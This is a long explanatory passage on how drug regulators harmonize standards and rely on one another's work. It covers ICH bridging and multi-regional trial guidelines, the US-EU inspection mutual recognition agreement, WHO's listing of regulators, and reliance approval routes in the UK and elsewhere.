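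Next, the reviewers consider how sensitive the drug is to ethnic factors. E5 lists warning signs, including a narrow gap between effective and harmful doses, a steep rise in effect as the dose increases, and dependence on a single enzyme to break the drug down. This tablet depends on the enzyme CYP2C19. Roughly one Japanese person in five has an inactive form of it, compared with perhaps one European in thirty. In a small study of blood levels, people with the inactive form had twice the normal exposure to the drug.

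Because of this difference, 40 milligrams may not suit Japanese patients, but the company does not have to repeat the whole program. Lower blood pressure is an accepted sign that such a drug works, and it appears within weeks. The company therefore gives 200 Japanese patients a placebo or a dose of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams for eight weeks. In patients taking 20 milligrams, blood pressure falls as much as it did in Europeans taking 40, with no more dizziness. Japan can then approve the 20-milligram dose and use the European trials as evidence of long-term benefit.

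If no dose achieved the European effect, the reviewers could ask for a full trial. If the drug were an antidepressant, a short study of a biological measure would not be enough, because doctors in the two countries might diagnose and rate depression differently. E5 would then suggest a controlled trial in Japanese patients.

The saving leaves Japan with less safety information about its own patients. Only 150 of the 200 patients received the drug, so a side effect that affects one Japanese patient in a thousand would have about a one-in-seven chance of appearing even once. E5 lets the regulator ask for a separate safety study if the foreign data suggest a particular danger. Otherwise, Japan relies on the European trials and on monitoring after approval to detect rare side effects.

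E5 also leaves much to judgment. Two regulators could both follow the guideline, read the same blood-level study, and disagree about whether a bridging study is necessary.

### Planning one trial for several regions

Companies do bridging studies after finishing their main trials abroad, so patients in the second country wait longer for the drug. Guideline E17, adopted in 2017, covers trials that recruit patients in several regions at once under one protocol. Such trials resemble the concurrent validation of an aircraft, in which both authorities state their requirements while the design can still change.

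Under E17, the company identifies the relevant ethnic factors early and discusses the trial plan with the regulators. They all need to agree on a comparison treatment and a main measure of success. The main analysis covers all patients together, on the assumption that the drug works in the whole population. The company also decides in advance which regions or groups of patients are similar enough to combine, and examines whether the results are consistent among them.

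E17 advises against requiring a statistically significant result in every region. If a trial needs 2,000 patients to demonstrate an effect, demonstrating it separately in each of five regions would take about 10,000, as many as running five separate trials.

Regional results can also mislead. Suppose a drug works equally well everywhere, and a trial split evenly among five regions has a 90 percent chance of showing that the drug works at the usual 5 percent significance level. The expected result for the whole trial is about 3.24 standard errors above zero. A single region has a fifth of the patients, so its expected result is 3.24 divided by the square root of 5, or about 1.45 standard errors. By chance alone, each region has a 7 percent probability of showing no benefit or harm. The probability that this happens in at least one of the five is about 32 percent.

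A regulator that looked only at its own patients would therefore reject some good drugs. But a regulator can also mistake a real regional difference for chance when patient numbers are small. Under E17, the company should look for an explanation, such as a difference in dose per kilogram or in other treatments, before dismissing an odd regional result.

Joining an international trial can require local preparation. Japan has a notification on when a company should first run a small early-stage study in Japanese people, and PMDA (2026) described an open symposium on the subject. International trials may start without countries that require these studies too often.

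### What harmonization has saved

The most specific evidence concerns animals, and it comes from experts who worked on the guidelines. They compared the tests that regulators used to expect with those that the ICH now accepts:

- To find out whether a drug causes cancer, companies used to treat at least 500 ordinary mice for two years. The ICH allows a six-month study in genetically modified mice, which needs less than half as many animals.
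- The longest toxicity studies in non-rodents, typically dogs or monkeys, fell from twelve months to nine.
- Companies no longer need to test a single large dose in two animal species, because the ICH concluded that the results had no regulatory value.

These figures describe savings per drug under the rules, not the number of animals that companies actually used, which would also depend on how many drugs were in development.

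Harmonization probably accounts for much of the reduction in animal testing, because a company that sells worldwide has to satisfy the most demanding regulator. When one authority drops a test, it saves few animals until the others drop it too. Better science might have brought some of the reductions without the ICH.

The ICH tested one proposed reduction more carefully. Starting in 2012, it examined whether a drug's pharmacology and shorter toxicity studies could predict the outcome of two-year cancer studies in rats. Companies made predictions before the rat results were known, and regulators compared the predictions with the results over eight or nine years. The evidence supported dropping the rat study for certain drugs. Such a comparison is a good way to decide which tests to drop, because it shows what regulators would have missed without them.

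Evidence on trials, time and money is much weaker. Contributors to the ICH's anniversary publication claim that common guidelines eliminated duplicate country-by-country studies, shortened development and helped lower prices. Most of these contributors were regulators or industry representatives who had worked in the ICH, and they gave no estimates of the savings. Lembit Rägo, head of an international organization for medical science, called in the same publication for a fund to research how the guidelines affect drug development, so that the ICH would depend less on expert opinion and more on evidence.

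It is still plausible that harmonization reduces the number of trials companies run, as the Japanese bridging example suggests. To measure the reduction, researchers would need to know which trials companies would have run without the guidelines. Comparing the number of trials before and after 1990 would not separate the ICH's effect from changes in science, markets and the kinds of drugs under development.

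### Who writes the standards, and who pays for them

Drug companies help write the tests their own products must pass, which is an obvious conflict of interest. They also help finance the work. In 2017 the ICH's budget was about $1.7 million, and each founding member paid about $238,000, according to *ICH Transparency* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The three founding trade associations therefore contributed roughly 40 percent of the budget.

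A shorter toxicity study spares animals, but it also saves companies money and gives slow-developing harm less time to appear. The ICH limits industry's influence mainly through procedure. Only regulators adopt guidelines, and since the reform a regulator has chaired the procedural side of each working group. These rules prevent industry from outvoting regulators, but industry still influences the draft because the experts have usually settled the technical choices before the regulators vote.

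Makers of generic drugs have a different complaint. They copy existing medicines and rarely run large trials, so E5 and E17 save them little, while stricter rules on impurities, stability and factories raise their costs. They were not full members during the ICH's first 25 years. Their international association joined in June 2016 and later won a seat on the management committee, according to Citeline's *IGBA Celebrates ICH Re-Election And CEO Committee Progress*. The ICH has since begun to harmonize the studies that show a generic reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original, which should help these companies directly. Patricia Tagliari of Brazil's regulator argued in the anniversary publication that shared rules help local manufacturers enter foreign markets.

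Poorer countries have had less say than the founders over standards that increasingly apply to them. Before a regulator can become a member, it must have implemented the guidelines on stability, the manufacture of active ingredients and good clinical practice. It must then plan to adopt five more within five years. In effect, it accepts many of the founders' decisions before it can vote on new ones. Even after the reform, founding and standing members supplied 58 percent of the experts in the working groups in May 2021, and observers 8 percent.

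The climates of the ICH's founders are mostly temperate, and this shaped its rules for stability testing. Under the original guideline, manufacturers stored samples at 25 degrees Celsius for the long-term test. The ICH later wrote a guideline for hotter climates but withdrew it in 2006, leaving the countries concerned and WHO to set the test conditions. A manufacturer could therefore meet the common standard and still need more tests for a hot and humid country. The ICH published a new stability guideline on November 26, 2026, as RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reported, and regulators now have to implement it.

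The ICH has responded to complaints about unequal influence by admitting more members and offering training. Cathy Parker, formerly of Health Canada, argued that poorer countries should aim for full ICH standards because patients there deserve more than a minimum. Her argument is fair on safety, but patients may have fewer medicines if local factories cannot afford to meet those standards. Mike Ward, who has worked for Health Canada and WHO, proposed using the relevant guidelines in poorer countries while giving their regulators continued support.

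Common requirements carry a risk for rich countries as well. When the ICH decides that a test is worthless, all its members can stop requiring it at about the same time. If the decision is wrong, no member's routine requirements will reveal the mistake. Similarly, under the shared American and European rule on modified aircraft, neither side's routine requirements revealed the problem with the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensors.

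## How drug regulators check each other's competence before relying

Two regulators can adopt the same ICH guideline and still differ in how well they enforce it. Before one relies on the other's work, it needs evidence that the other's staff are competent, independent and numerous enough. Drug regulators get this evidence in two main ways. They can assess each other, as the United States and the EU do under their agreement on GMP inspections, or they can use the evaluations of regulators that WHO publishes.

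A GMP inspection checks whether a drug factory follows good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines. Inspectors look at several areas, including the raw materials, the operating procedures, the testing laboratory and how the company investigates defects. These inspections are a natural place to begin relying on a foreign regulator, because a French and an American inspector in the same factory see the same equipment and records.

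### Why the 1998 agreement stalled

The first attempt was an annex on medicines in a wider US–European trade agreement that took effect on December 1, 1998. The two sides had three years to decide whether their inspection systems were equivalent before they would routinely endorse each other's reports. The FDA had to assess 15 member states. It expected to spend about $10 million and 125 staff-years by the end of the first year of operation, according to GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999).

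The annex set about 30 criteria, and eight months into the transition the FDA still had no method for applying them. Its officials acknowledged that they had not identified which features of the American system a European one needed to share. They planned to work this out during the first assessments. To treat all countries equally, they also planned to postpone every final judgment until the end of the transition, even for a country that clearly qualified in the first year.

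The two sides had not agreed on what GMP meant. The original text, the *Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)*, contains two definitions and a note that the parties would revisit them. In June 1999 they settled the disagreement by assigning one definition to each side.

Public Citizen (2000), an American consumer group, thought the FDA's criteria were so vague that it would be too easy to find a European authority equivalent. One criterion was whether an authority had the legal power to inspect. Public Citizen said that most European authorities surely had this power, and that the FDA should ask how many inspections they carried out, how long these lasted, and whether similar violations brought similar penalties. It also objected to the FDA's secrecy, since the agency planned to publish its reasons for a positive decision only after making it and to explain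 a negative one only to the country concerned.

FDA's *CDER Report to the Nation* (2003) reports that the transition period ended with two important issues unresolved. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) identifies confidentiality and the competence of the national authorities as the main obstacles. The FDA's doubts about competence became critical in 2004, when ten more countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the EU. The annex required a joint committee to agree unanimously on the list of equivalent authorities, so the FDA could start with the countries it trusted only if the EU accepted a partial list.

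### What changed in 2017

The two sides signed a replacement in early 2017, which appears in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (2017). It differs from the original in these ways:

| | 1998 annex | 2017 annex |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that an authority qualifies | A joint committee, unanimously | Each side for itself |
| Criteria | About 30 | Seven |
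| Start | After a three-year transition | Once the FDA had assessed eight national authorities, with others joining as they qualified |
| What the receiving regulator accepts | Normally the whole report, including its judgment on compliance | The factual findings |
| Right to inspect anyway | Mainly when the two sides could not resolve a disagreement about a report | At any time, after written notice |
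| Suspending an authority | Through committees, and automatically if they could not agree | By written notice with reasons |

The agreement probably became workable mainly because the receiving regulator began to accept the other's factual findings without having to accept its conclusions. If French inspectors report that a factory failed to investigate contaminated batches, for example, the FDA accepts that this happened but decides for itself whether it violates American rules and what to do about it. The two sides thus recognize each other's inspections, which they normally don't repeat, but each makes its own decision about the factory. The change also made it easier for the FDA to assess foreign inspectorates, which had to observe and report accurately but did not have to reach the same verdict as the FDA.

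The agreement also depends on full inspection reports. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) found that all the other mutual recognition agreements on medicines worked mainly by exchanging certificates, with reports available on request. A certificate shows only that a factory passed, whereas a report contains the evidence, and a regulator that reads many reports can judge how carefully the other side's inspectors work.

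Confidentiality had been such an obstacle because inspection reports also contain trade secrets. In April 2017 the FDA was still removing trade secrets from the reports it sent to Europe, although EMA argued that a 2012 US law allowed the FDA to share them. The FDA first certified that every member state could protect this information, and the two sides then made a special confidentiality commitment to keep redactions to a minimum.

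### How the FDA assessed 28 countries

Under the 2017 annex, a regulator qualifies if it:

- has the legal authority to inspect factories against a GMP standard;
- manages conflicts of interest ethically;
- can evaluate risks and reduce them;
- maintains appropriate oversight of the factories in its jurisdiction;
- has sufficient resources and uses them;
- employs trained inspectors who can identify practices that may harm patients;
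- has the means to protect the public from poor-quality drugs.

The requirement to use resources, as well as have them, partly answers Public Citizen's complaint. The list still sets no minimum number of inspections.

The FDA had begun gathering evidence in 2014, well before the new annex. EU officials already audited the national inspectorates under the Joint Audit Programme, and the FDA sent experts to observe. Each audit included a real factory inspection, where the FDA's experts could watch both the national inspectors and the EU auditors assessing them. Observing cost the FDA much less than designing and running 28 audits of its own. It also showed the FDA how strict the EU's auditors were, which mattered because they would do most of the checking in later years.

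Each national authority then submitted a file containing the audit report with any corrective measures, a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest, and an inventory of the country's drug factories. The file also included four inspection reports, one of them from the inspection the auditors had observed, and the training records of the inspectors who conducted them. The FDA could ask for more material.

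Once the FDA had an English translation, it had 70 days to decide. Its two assessment teams could handle two countries at a time. If every decision had taken the full 70 days, assessing 28 countries would have taken about 980 days. The first files were due on January 1, 2017, and the annex set a deadline of July 15, 2019, only 925 days later. If the FDA rejected an authority, it had to explain the deficiencies in enough detail for the authority to correct them and ask for a reassessment.

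The EU had only one regulator to assess, the FDA. It audited the FDA much as it audits its own inspectorates and compared American and European legal requirements. *MRA*, a trade news item, reports that Britain's medicines regulator agreed in 2015 to lead the assessment team. The team could also draw on audits by the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a network of inspectorates. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* notes that membership in that network gives some assurance of quality but is not mutual recognition. The EU confirmed the FDA's equivalence in June 2017.

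The agreement began operating on November 1, 2017, with the eight countries the FDA had recognized by then: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Recognizes Eight EU Authorities, Triggers Mutual Recognition Provisions*. Twelve more followed in 2018. Germany qualified on June 26, 2019, and Slovakia was the last to qualify, on July 11, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

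The FDA recognized Slovakia four days before the July 15 deadline. If it had not assessed every member state by then, the annex would have ended, provided that all the countries had submitted their files on time. The EU could also end the annex by formally disputing an assessment, if the joint committee could not settle the dispute. These terms gave the FDA a strong reason to finish on time, and perhaps a reason to be lenient.

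The FDA could limit its recognition of an authority to some kinds of work. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* shows that its recognition of Malta excludes sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent drugs. Its recognition of Slovakia covers only chemically synthesized active ingredients for medicines taken by mouth, and only if the factory makes nothing else. The agreement therefore covered every member state in 2019, but it covered very little of what a drug factory in Slovakia might make.

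### How the agreement works in practice

If the FDA wants to check a German factory that makes a tablet already on the American market, it asks the German authority for its latest inspection report, which should arrive within 30 days. If the report is satisfactory, the FDA can leave the factory off its own inspection schedule. If the report has gaps, the FDA can ask for clarification or request a new inspection, naming the issues it wants examined. The German authority has 15 days to say whether it will carry out that inspection in the time requested. If it declines, the FDA can inspect the factory itself, and German inspectors may join the visit.

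The FDA can also reject a report if it finds serious inconsistencies in it or if defects turn up in the product after sale, but it must give its reasons. It can carry out its own inspection even without such problems, although the annex describes these inspections as an exception to normal practice.

EU law normally requires importers to test each batch of medicine that arrives from outside the EU. Since July 11, 2019, they have been able to skip this testing for human medicines made and tested in the United States, if a manufacturer's certificate accompanies the batch. The exemption began only once the FDA had recognized all the member states, the last of which was Slovakia.

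The agreement permanently excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, and immunological products for animals. It also leaves out gene and cell therapies and, so far, medicines for use in clinical trials. The joint committee had until July 2022 to consider adding vaccines and medicines derived from plasma. The FDA then decided to take up the question again in July 2025, and in June 2026 EMA still described the decision as one for a later stage.

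The agreement between the US and the EU has also covered veterinary medicines since May 30, 2023, at first with 16 member states. Many countries have a separate inspectorate for these products, so the FDA had to carry out a new round of assessments, which it completed on May 29, 2026. Since October 1, 2025, EU authorities have also been able to use FDA inspections of factories outside the United States. They decide case by case whether an FDA report justifies postponing an inspection they would otherwise need before approving a medicine. The FDA has similar agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

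#### Inspections saved

In *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, Abdoo (2019) reported for the FDA that by December 2019 the agency had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. European authorities had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at theirs.

These numbers cover about two years, and for most of that time the FDA had recognized only some of the member states, so the yearly savings have probably grown. But the numbers count deferred visits, not how many of those visits the FDA would eventually have to make. They also don't show whether the FDA used the time to inspect riskier factories elsewhere, which was the main public health argument for the agreement, or whether European inspectors found the problems that American inspectors would have found. Abdoo agreed that the FDA needed more than operational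 data after a National Academies committee found surprisingly little evidence on how well such agreements work anywhere.

### WHO's public ratings

Few regulators would have the resources to do what the FDA did. If each of the ICH's 25 members assessed all the others, that would take 600 assessments, while a shared evaluator would need only 25.

For years, governments and aid agencies relied on the label "stringent regulatory authority" instead of assessing each regulator's competence. The Global Fund, which pays for medicines in poorer countries, published the first definition in 2008 to guide its purchasing, and WHO also used the label. A regulator counted as stringent if it belonged to the ICH. In 2017 a WHO expert committee limited the label to regulators that had joined before October 23, 2015, the day the ICH reorganized to admit more countries.

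ICH membership is poor evidence of competence because it depends as much on who founded the ICH as on how well a regulator does its work. Brazil's regulator joined after the cutoff, so it could not earn the label however good its work became, while a founder's regulator could have deteriorated badly and kept it. WHO wanted a more transparent, robust and equitable measure, and more regulators for others to rely on.

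WHO (2021) set out the replacement in its policy on WHO Listed Authorities, and a second edition extends the system to medical devices. The evaluation begins with the Global Benchmarking Tool, which WHO uses to assess a country's whole regulatory system and place it at one of four maturity levels:

1. Some elements of a regulatory system exist.
2. The system is evolving and partially performs the essential functions.
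3. The system is stable, well-functioning and integrated.
4. The system performs at an advanced level and continuously improves.

WHO estimated in 2025 that two-thirds of its member states had not reached level 3. For those countries, the tool is mainly a way to identify what to improve.

To become a listed authority, a regulator must have reached level 3 overall and meet the level 4 indicators for each function and type of product it wants the listing to cover. Its government has to ask for the evaluation. WHO and the regulator then agree on a plan for a second stage, which examines whether the regulator has performed consistently over time and followed international standards. WHO takes earlier audits into account to save effort. An advisory committee with members from different regions reviews the evaluation and recommends a decision to WHO.

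WHO's public list gives the scope of each listing, so a regulator might appear for medicines but not for vaccines. It also states what evidence WHO reviewed. A listed authority may rely on others for particular tasks, but it cannot be listed for work it leaves entirely to someone else. This keeps WHO from recommending a reference authority that merely passes on another regulator's judgments.

Mezher (2020) reported in *WHO drafts recommendations for regulatory reliance* that WHO offers the list as a reference for regulators that practice reliance. Several countries have approval procedures that depend on such lists.

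### What each method can detect

The FDA's method is better at revealing weak inspectors because it includes watching them work and reading their reports, but the sample is small. If an inspectorate does a poor job on one visit in ten, there is about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) that four randomly chosen reports all come from good visits. The real sample probably makes inspectors look better than a random one would, since those on the observed visit know that auditors are watching. The method should reliably expose an inspectorate that cannot do the work, but it could easily miss one that is sometimes careless.

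WHO assesses far more of a regulator's system than the FDA did, including functions unrelated to factories. This breadth helps a small regulator that wants to rely on a foreign approval, because it needs to know about more than the quality of GMP inspections. The drawback is that WHO measures performance against international standards, while the FDA assessed whether foreign reports would give it the information it needs under American law. WHO's list also can't be used to judge regulators whose governments have never applied for listing.

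The two methods also treat groups of countries differently. WHO can list a regional system as a single authority if common rules ensure that its members are equivalent. The FDA insisted on assessing each EU country separately, even though they all worked under the same European rules. It trusted Slovakia with much less than it did France, a difference that a single rating for the whole group would have hidden.

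#### Noticing decline

A regulator that was competent when it was assessed may later lose staff, money or independence. The US–EU agreement requires each member state's inspectorate to be audited every five to six years, and the FDA may observe the audit. If six years pass without one, the FDA can do the audit itself. An inspectorate that deteriorates at a random point in a six-year cycle will go three years, on average, before its next audit. By comparison, the FAA and EASA sample each other's approvals every year. Between audits, the FDA depends on reports, alerts about defective products, and its right to inspect. It can suspend an authority as soon as it can give reasons, though it normally continues to accept reports from before the suspension.

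A WHO listing initially lasts five years. Once WHO renews it, the listing has no expiration date. WHO then monitors the authority continuously and re-evaluates it if something raises enough concern. This is efficient if WHO learns of problems, but a slow decline may produce no single event that prompts a re-evaluation. WHO can remove an authority from the list and must then publish its reasons. Removal would warn everyone who uses the list at once, which a suspension between two partners might not do. But it would also embarrass a member government, so WHO may hesitate.

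The FDA's recent staffing losses show how hard it is to decide when a regulator's decline matters. GAO found that since November 2021 the FDA had generally lost drug investigators faster than it hired them. Many of those remaining were relatively inexperienced, and the FDA completed fewer inspections as a result. When the EU recognized the FDA in 2017, its seven criteria included sufficient resources and trained inspectors. The shortage does not prove that the FDA now fails either criterion, and the EU has since relied on it more by accepting its inspections in other countries. But the annex requires each side to report only significant changes to its rules, inspection procedures and monitoring programs, not a loss of staff.

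Reliance also removes some of the evidence that would reveal a decline in inspectors' competence. When the FDA inspected a French factory soon after French inspectors had been there, it could compare the two sets of findings. Each of the 157 deferred inspections saved a trip but also removed the chance to make such a comparison. The 1998 annex would have kept a few comparisons by including a limited number of joint inspections in routine monitoring. The 2017 version relies on periodic audits instead. A few joint visits to randomly chosen factories each year would show both sides whether their inspectors still notice the same things.

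## Approving a medicine on the strength of another regulator's review

Once a regulator has decided which foreign authorities it trusts, it can use their work to approve particular medicines. It most needs the assessment report, in which the reference authority's reviewers evaluate the company's studies. It also needs evidence that the factories follow good manufacturing practice, usually a certificate or an inspection report, and proof that the product is the same one the reference authority reviewed.

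An assessment report normally goes through several versions as reviewers raise objections and the company answers them. The final version gives the conclusion, but the earlier ones show which points the reviewers doubted and what changed their minds, so a regulator with little time can start with those points. Redaction removes commercial secrets, such as details of how the company makes the drug, which can make a report much less useful.

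As with the blood-pressure tablet, the relying regulator still has to consider the local climate and the other medicines its patients take. It also considers how common the disease is and whether the label suits local medical practice, and it checks any factory that the reference authority never assessed. It can then approve the medicine, refuse it or ask the company for more evidence.

### The UK's International Recognition Procedure

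The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) introduced its current reliance procedure on January 1, 2024, replacing narrower arrangements for EU approvals. It accepts approvals from the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Singapore and the EU, including those of the EU's national regulators. According to MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, the agency carries out a targeted assessment of each application and can refuse it. In WHO's terms, the procedure is therefore reliance rather than recognition, despite its name.

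A company can apply if one of these authorities has approved the same product, meaning one with the same ingredients, in the same amounts and the same form, such as a tablet. The applicant normally has to belong to the same group of companies as the holder of that approval. The reference authority must have done its own full review, so an approval that relied on another regulator does not count. WHO proposed this rule for all regulators in 2020 and then softened it. Emergency and canceled approvals do not count either, and the MHRA excludes herbal and homeopathic products.

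The MHRA requires the complete assessment package in English, with nothing redacted except personal information. The company has to obtain the package itself, since the reference authority has no duty to send anything. The company also submits the approved label, its answers to the reference authority's questions, and a list of differences between the two applications. It must disclose whether any other reference authority has refused or suspended the product. Otherwise, a company with one approval and several refusals could show the MHRA only the approval.

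The MHRA then handles the application by one of two routes:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum age of the foreign approval | 2 years | 5 years |
| Timetable | 60 calendar days | 110 calendar days |
| Pause for the company to answer questions | None | One, at day 70, normally up to 60 days |
| If major objections remain | The application may move to Route B | The MHRA consults its expert commission, and the 210-day national timetable applies |

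The limit for Route B was 10 years until July 13, 2026, when the MHRA tightened several rules, according to the Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult, a British research organization. Companies must now also give eight weeks' notice of an application for a new active substance, and get only one chance to correct an incomplete file.

More than 20 criteria can send an application to Route B. Some concern differences in the product, such as an extra factory, a substantially changed manufacturing process or a new shelf life. Others concern evidence that two competent reviewers might judge differently, such as a main trial with no comparison group. Gene therapies and first-of-their-kind drugs also go to Route B, as do products whose environmental risks the reference authority did not assess. These criteria serve a similar purpose to the Non-Basic criteria in aviation, but the MHRA can overrule a company's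 choice of route, whereas EASA has to accept the FAA's classification.

Suppose that last year the EU approved the blood-pressure tablet from the earlier examples, and that none of the Route B criteria apply. The MHRA checks that the application is complete and starts the review period. Its assessors read the EU reports, the list of differences and the proposed British label. The company may reword the approved use to fit British medical terms, but it may not widen it. If the assessors are satisfied, they approve the tablet by day 60. If they find a major problem that the company cannot resolve by then, they can take longer under Route B.

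The MHRA can refuse an application if it considers the evidence not robust enough, and the company has the same right of appeal as on the national route. When foreign regulators have reached different decisions on a product, the MHRA may examine the data in depth and extend the timetable.

A license granted by the MHRA is legally independent of the foreign one. If the EU later withdraws its approval, the British license remains valid until the MHRA acts. In practice, though, the MHRA continues to rely on the reference authority. Studies that the reference authority ordered as a condition of approval are normally compulsory in the UK too, and the company can usually wait for the reference authority to assess the results before formally submitting them to the MHRA. However, if the reference authority concludes at any stage of a renewal that the risks outweigh the benefits, the company must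 notify the MHRA without delay.

Other countries set different terms. Singapore's verification route takes 110 working days, or about five months, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025). New Zealand has proposed requiring two foreign approvals, so a company would have to wait for the slower of the two. Switzerland negotiates the label after its preliminary decision, which can delay approval even when the scientific review is quick. Brazil also has a reliance pathway and has joined OPEN, an EMA program in which foreign regulators follow EMA's reviews and attend some of its meetings.

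### How much time the British procedure saves

The procedure's first results came in March 2024, when the MHRA approved three established medicines by Route A in a median of 53 days. Established medicines contain active substances already in use, and many are generics. On the national route, 55 approvals had taken a median of 673 days, but that route was badly congested at the time. The MHRA had 1,167 overdue national applications in January 2024 and announced that December that it had cleared the backlog, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA eliminates backlog of medicines awaiting marketing authorisation*.

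The comparison has since become fairer. From April to June 2026, Route A took a median of 57 days and Route B 104, according to MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026). The national route took a median of 196 days for established medicines and 162 for new active substances. Reliance was still much faster, but for established medicines the national route took at most 3.5 times as long as Route A, down from about 13 times.

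For new active substances, reliance may sometimes be no faster than a full review. In September 2026, the MHRA approved them on the national route in a median of 86 days, while Route B, a reliance route, took 109. The difference could be chance, since a single month may include very few products and the MHRA does not publish separate reliance figures for new and established medicines. The figures do show that a full review by a well-organized regulator need not take longer than reliance.

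The medians also lie close to the deadlines of 60, 110 and 210 days, which suggests assessors often use most of the time they have. Approval times therefore reflect the timetable the MHRA chose as much as the work it saved. The hours assessors spent on each application would be a better measure of the saving.

Companies report a similar difference in speed. According to Pharmacy Business, Medicines UK, a trade group for generics makers, found that 85 percent of reliance applications based on EU approval finished in under three months, while 90 percent of national applications finished within 12 months. The group's figure for national applications is probably longer than the MHRA's because companies count the time they spend answering questions.

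None of these figures includes the wait for the reference authority. The FDA took a median of 240 days to review cancer drugs outside its joint-review program, according to Skerritt and colleagues. A company that waited for such a review and then used Route A would get British approval after about 300 days at the earliest. If it applied to both regulators at once and the MHRA took 162 days, British patients could have the drug more than four months sooner, less any time the company spent answering questions. Reliance saves the regulator work, but it can delay a new drug if it encourages companies to wait. This may be one reason the MHRA wants to assess at least half of innovative drugs itself, a goal reported in Pink Sheet's *‘At Least Half’ Of Novel Drug Filings To Take National Assessment Route*.

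### WHO's Collaborative Registration Procedure

The MHRA has specialists who could review a whole application if they had to. Many regulators in poorer countries do not, so WHO runs the Collaborative Registration Procedure to give them access to other authorities' reviews. Versions of the procedure cover medicines and diagnostic tests that WHO has assessed itself. In 2015 WHO began a pilot for medicines already reviewed by a "stringent regulatory authority", its former term for a trusted regulator.

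Any medicine or vaccine, including a generic, can qualify if it meets a public health need and has an approval or a positive scientific opinion from such an authority. An opinion is enough because EMA assesses some medicines intended for use outside the EU, including a malaria treatment and a vaginal ring to protect women from HIV. For these products, European reviewers can weigh the benefits for the patients who will use them, which they would not do in an ordinary review for the European market.

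The procedure works as follows:

1. The company sends the same application, in the ICH's common format, to each national regulator it chooses.
2. The reference authority checks a summary of the product's key quality information, so that the national regulators can confirm that they have the same product.
3. The national regulators receive the full assessment and the factory inspection reports, including confidential passages they need.
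4. Each regulator decides how far to rely on this material, does any further checks it wants, and approves or refuses the product. The target is a decision within 90 days.

WHO supports the exchange and trains the national regulators' staff, whereas a company applying in the UK has to collect the reports itself. Each regulator also applies its own law, so it can refuse a medicine that EMA has endorsed, for instance because the version offered locally differs from the one EMA endorsed or its local benefits are doubtful.

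By mid-2021, 26 national regulators and the Caribbean Community had joined. Companies had submitted 88 applications for 16 medicines, and 23 countries had granted 59 approvals. The EMA was the reference authority for 47 of these approvals and the MHRA for the other 12. Most of the medicines were for HIV, malaria, contraception or hemophilia. Namibia approved nine medicines, more than any other country.

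In an evaluation by WHO, the national regulators estimated that they had cut their review time by about 40 percent on average compared with their fastest ordinary procedures. That is a demanding comparison, but the figure is self-reported and WHO runs the scheme. Companies reported fewer factory inspections and fewer country-specific demands. Some regulators also began to use the ICH format for their other applications, a benefit the approval figures do not measure.

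Delays came mainly from incomplete applications and from differences between what the company sent the national regulator and what the reference authority had assessed. Power cuts and poor internet connections also caused delays. The national regulators asked for review time to be counted only from when they received the foreign report, which suggests that reports sometimes arrived late.

The procedure's main limitation is its small scale. If companies had submitted all 16 medicines in all 26 countries, there would have been 416 applications instead of 88, though not every country needed every medicine. Regulators complained that few companies applied, and companies complained that few regulators took part, so each side had less reason to join. Reliance can shorten a regulator's review, but the regulator can't approve a medicine until someone applies, and applications are also scarce outside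 this procedure. In East Africa, only one country received any applications for new active substances in 2020 and 2021, according to *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines of authorities*.

### Project Orbis: cancer drugs reviewed alongside the FDA

Regulators that review a medicine jointly don't have to wait for a reference authority to finish. The FDA's cancer center launched Project Orbis in May 2019 to let foreign regulators review promising cancer drugs alongside the FDA. Australia and Canada were the original partners, and Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK joined later. Japan became the eighth partner on September 10, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that publishes on drug regulation.

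The FDA coordinates the choice of drugs, and the MHRA refers companies' initial inquiries to it, according to MHRA's *Project Orbis*. A drug has to qualify for the FDA's priority review, which is faster than its standard one. What a partner can do then depends mostly on when the company applies to it, as an earlier version of MHRA's guidance shows:

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
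| Application to the partner | Within about a month of the FDA application | More than a month after it | Typically after FDA approval |
| The FDA shares its reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partner joins multi-country meetings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partner attends FDA review meetings | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Partner decides at nearly the same time as the FDA | Possible | No | No |

In Orbis Types A and B, regulators can discuss a doubtful result while they are all still forming an opinion. A partner might persuade the FDA to ask the company for another analysis, or learn why the FDA thinks it unnecessary. In Type C, the most common, partners essentially rely on a finished FDA review, so calling all of Orbis joint review overstates how much the regulators work together.

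Every partner makes its own decision, whichever type it uses. By early September 2024, the FDA had approved 101 applications through Orbis, and 88 of them had also been approved by at least one other country. Canada had approved 70 and Australia 64. A third of Orbis approvals were for new drugs, and most of the others extended existing drugs to new uses. IntuitionLabs counts 81 Orbis approvals among the FDA's 244 cancer drug approvals from 2019 to 2023, or about a third.

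### The Access Consortium: five regulators divide one application

The regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK share work more evenly in the Access Consortium, because none of them leads it permanently. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) says a company can use the scheme for a new active substance, or a new use of one, if it applies to two or more members. Under the Access Consortium's *Operational Procedures (OP)* (2021), the company first submits an expression of interest, and the regulators then divide the work.

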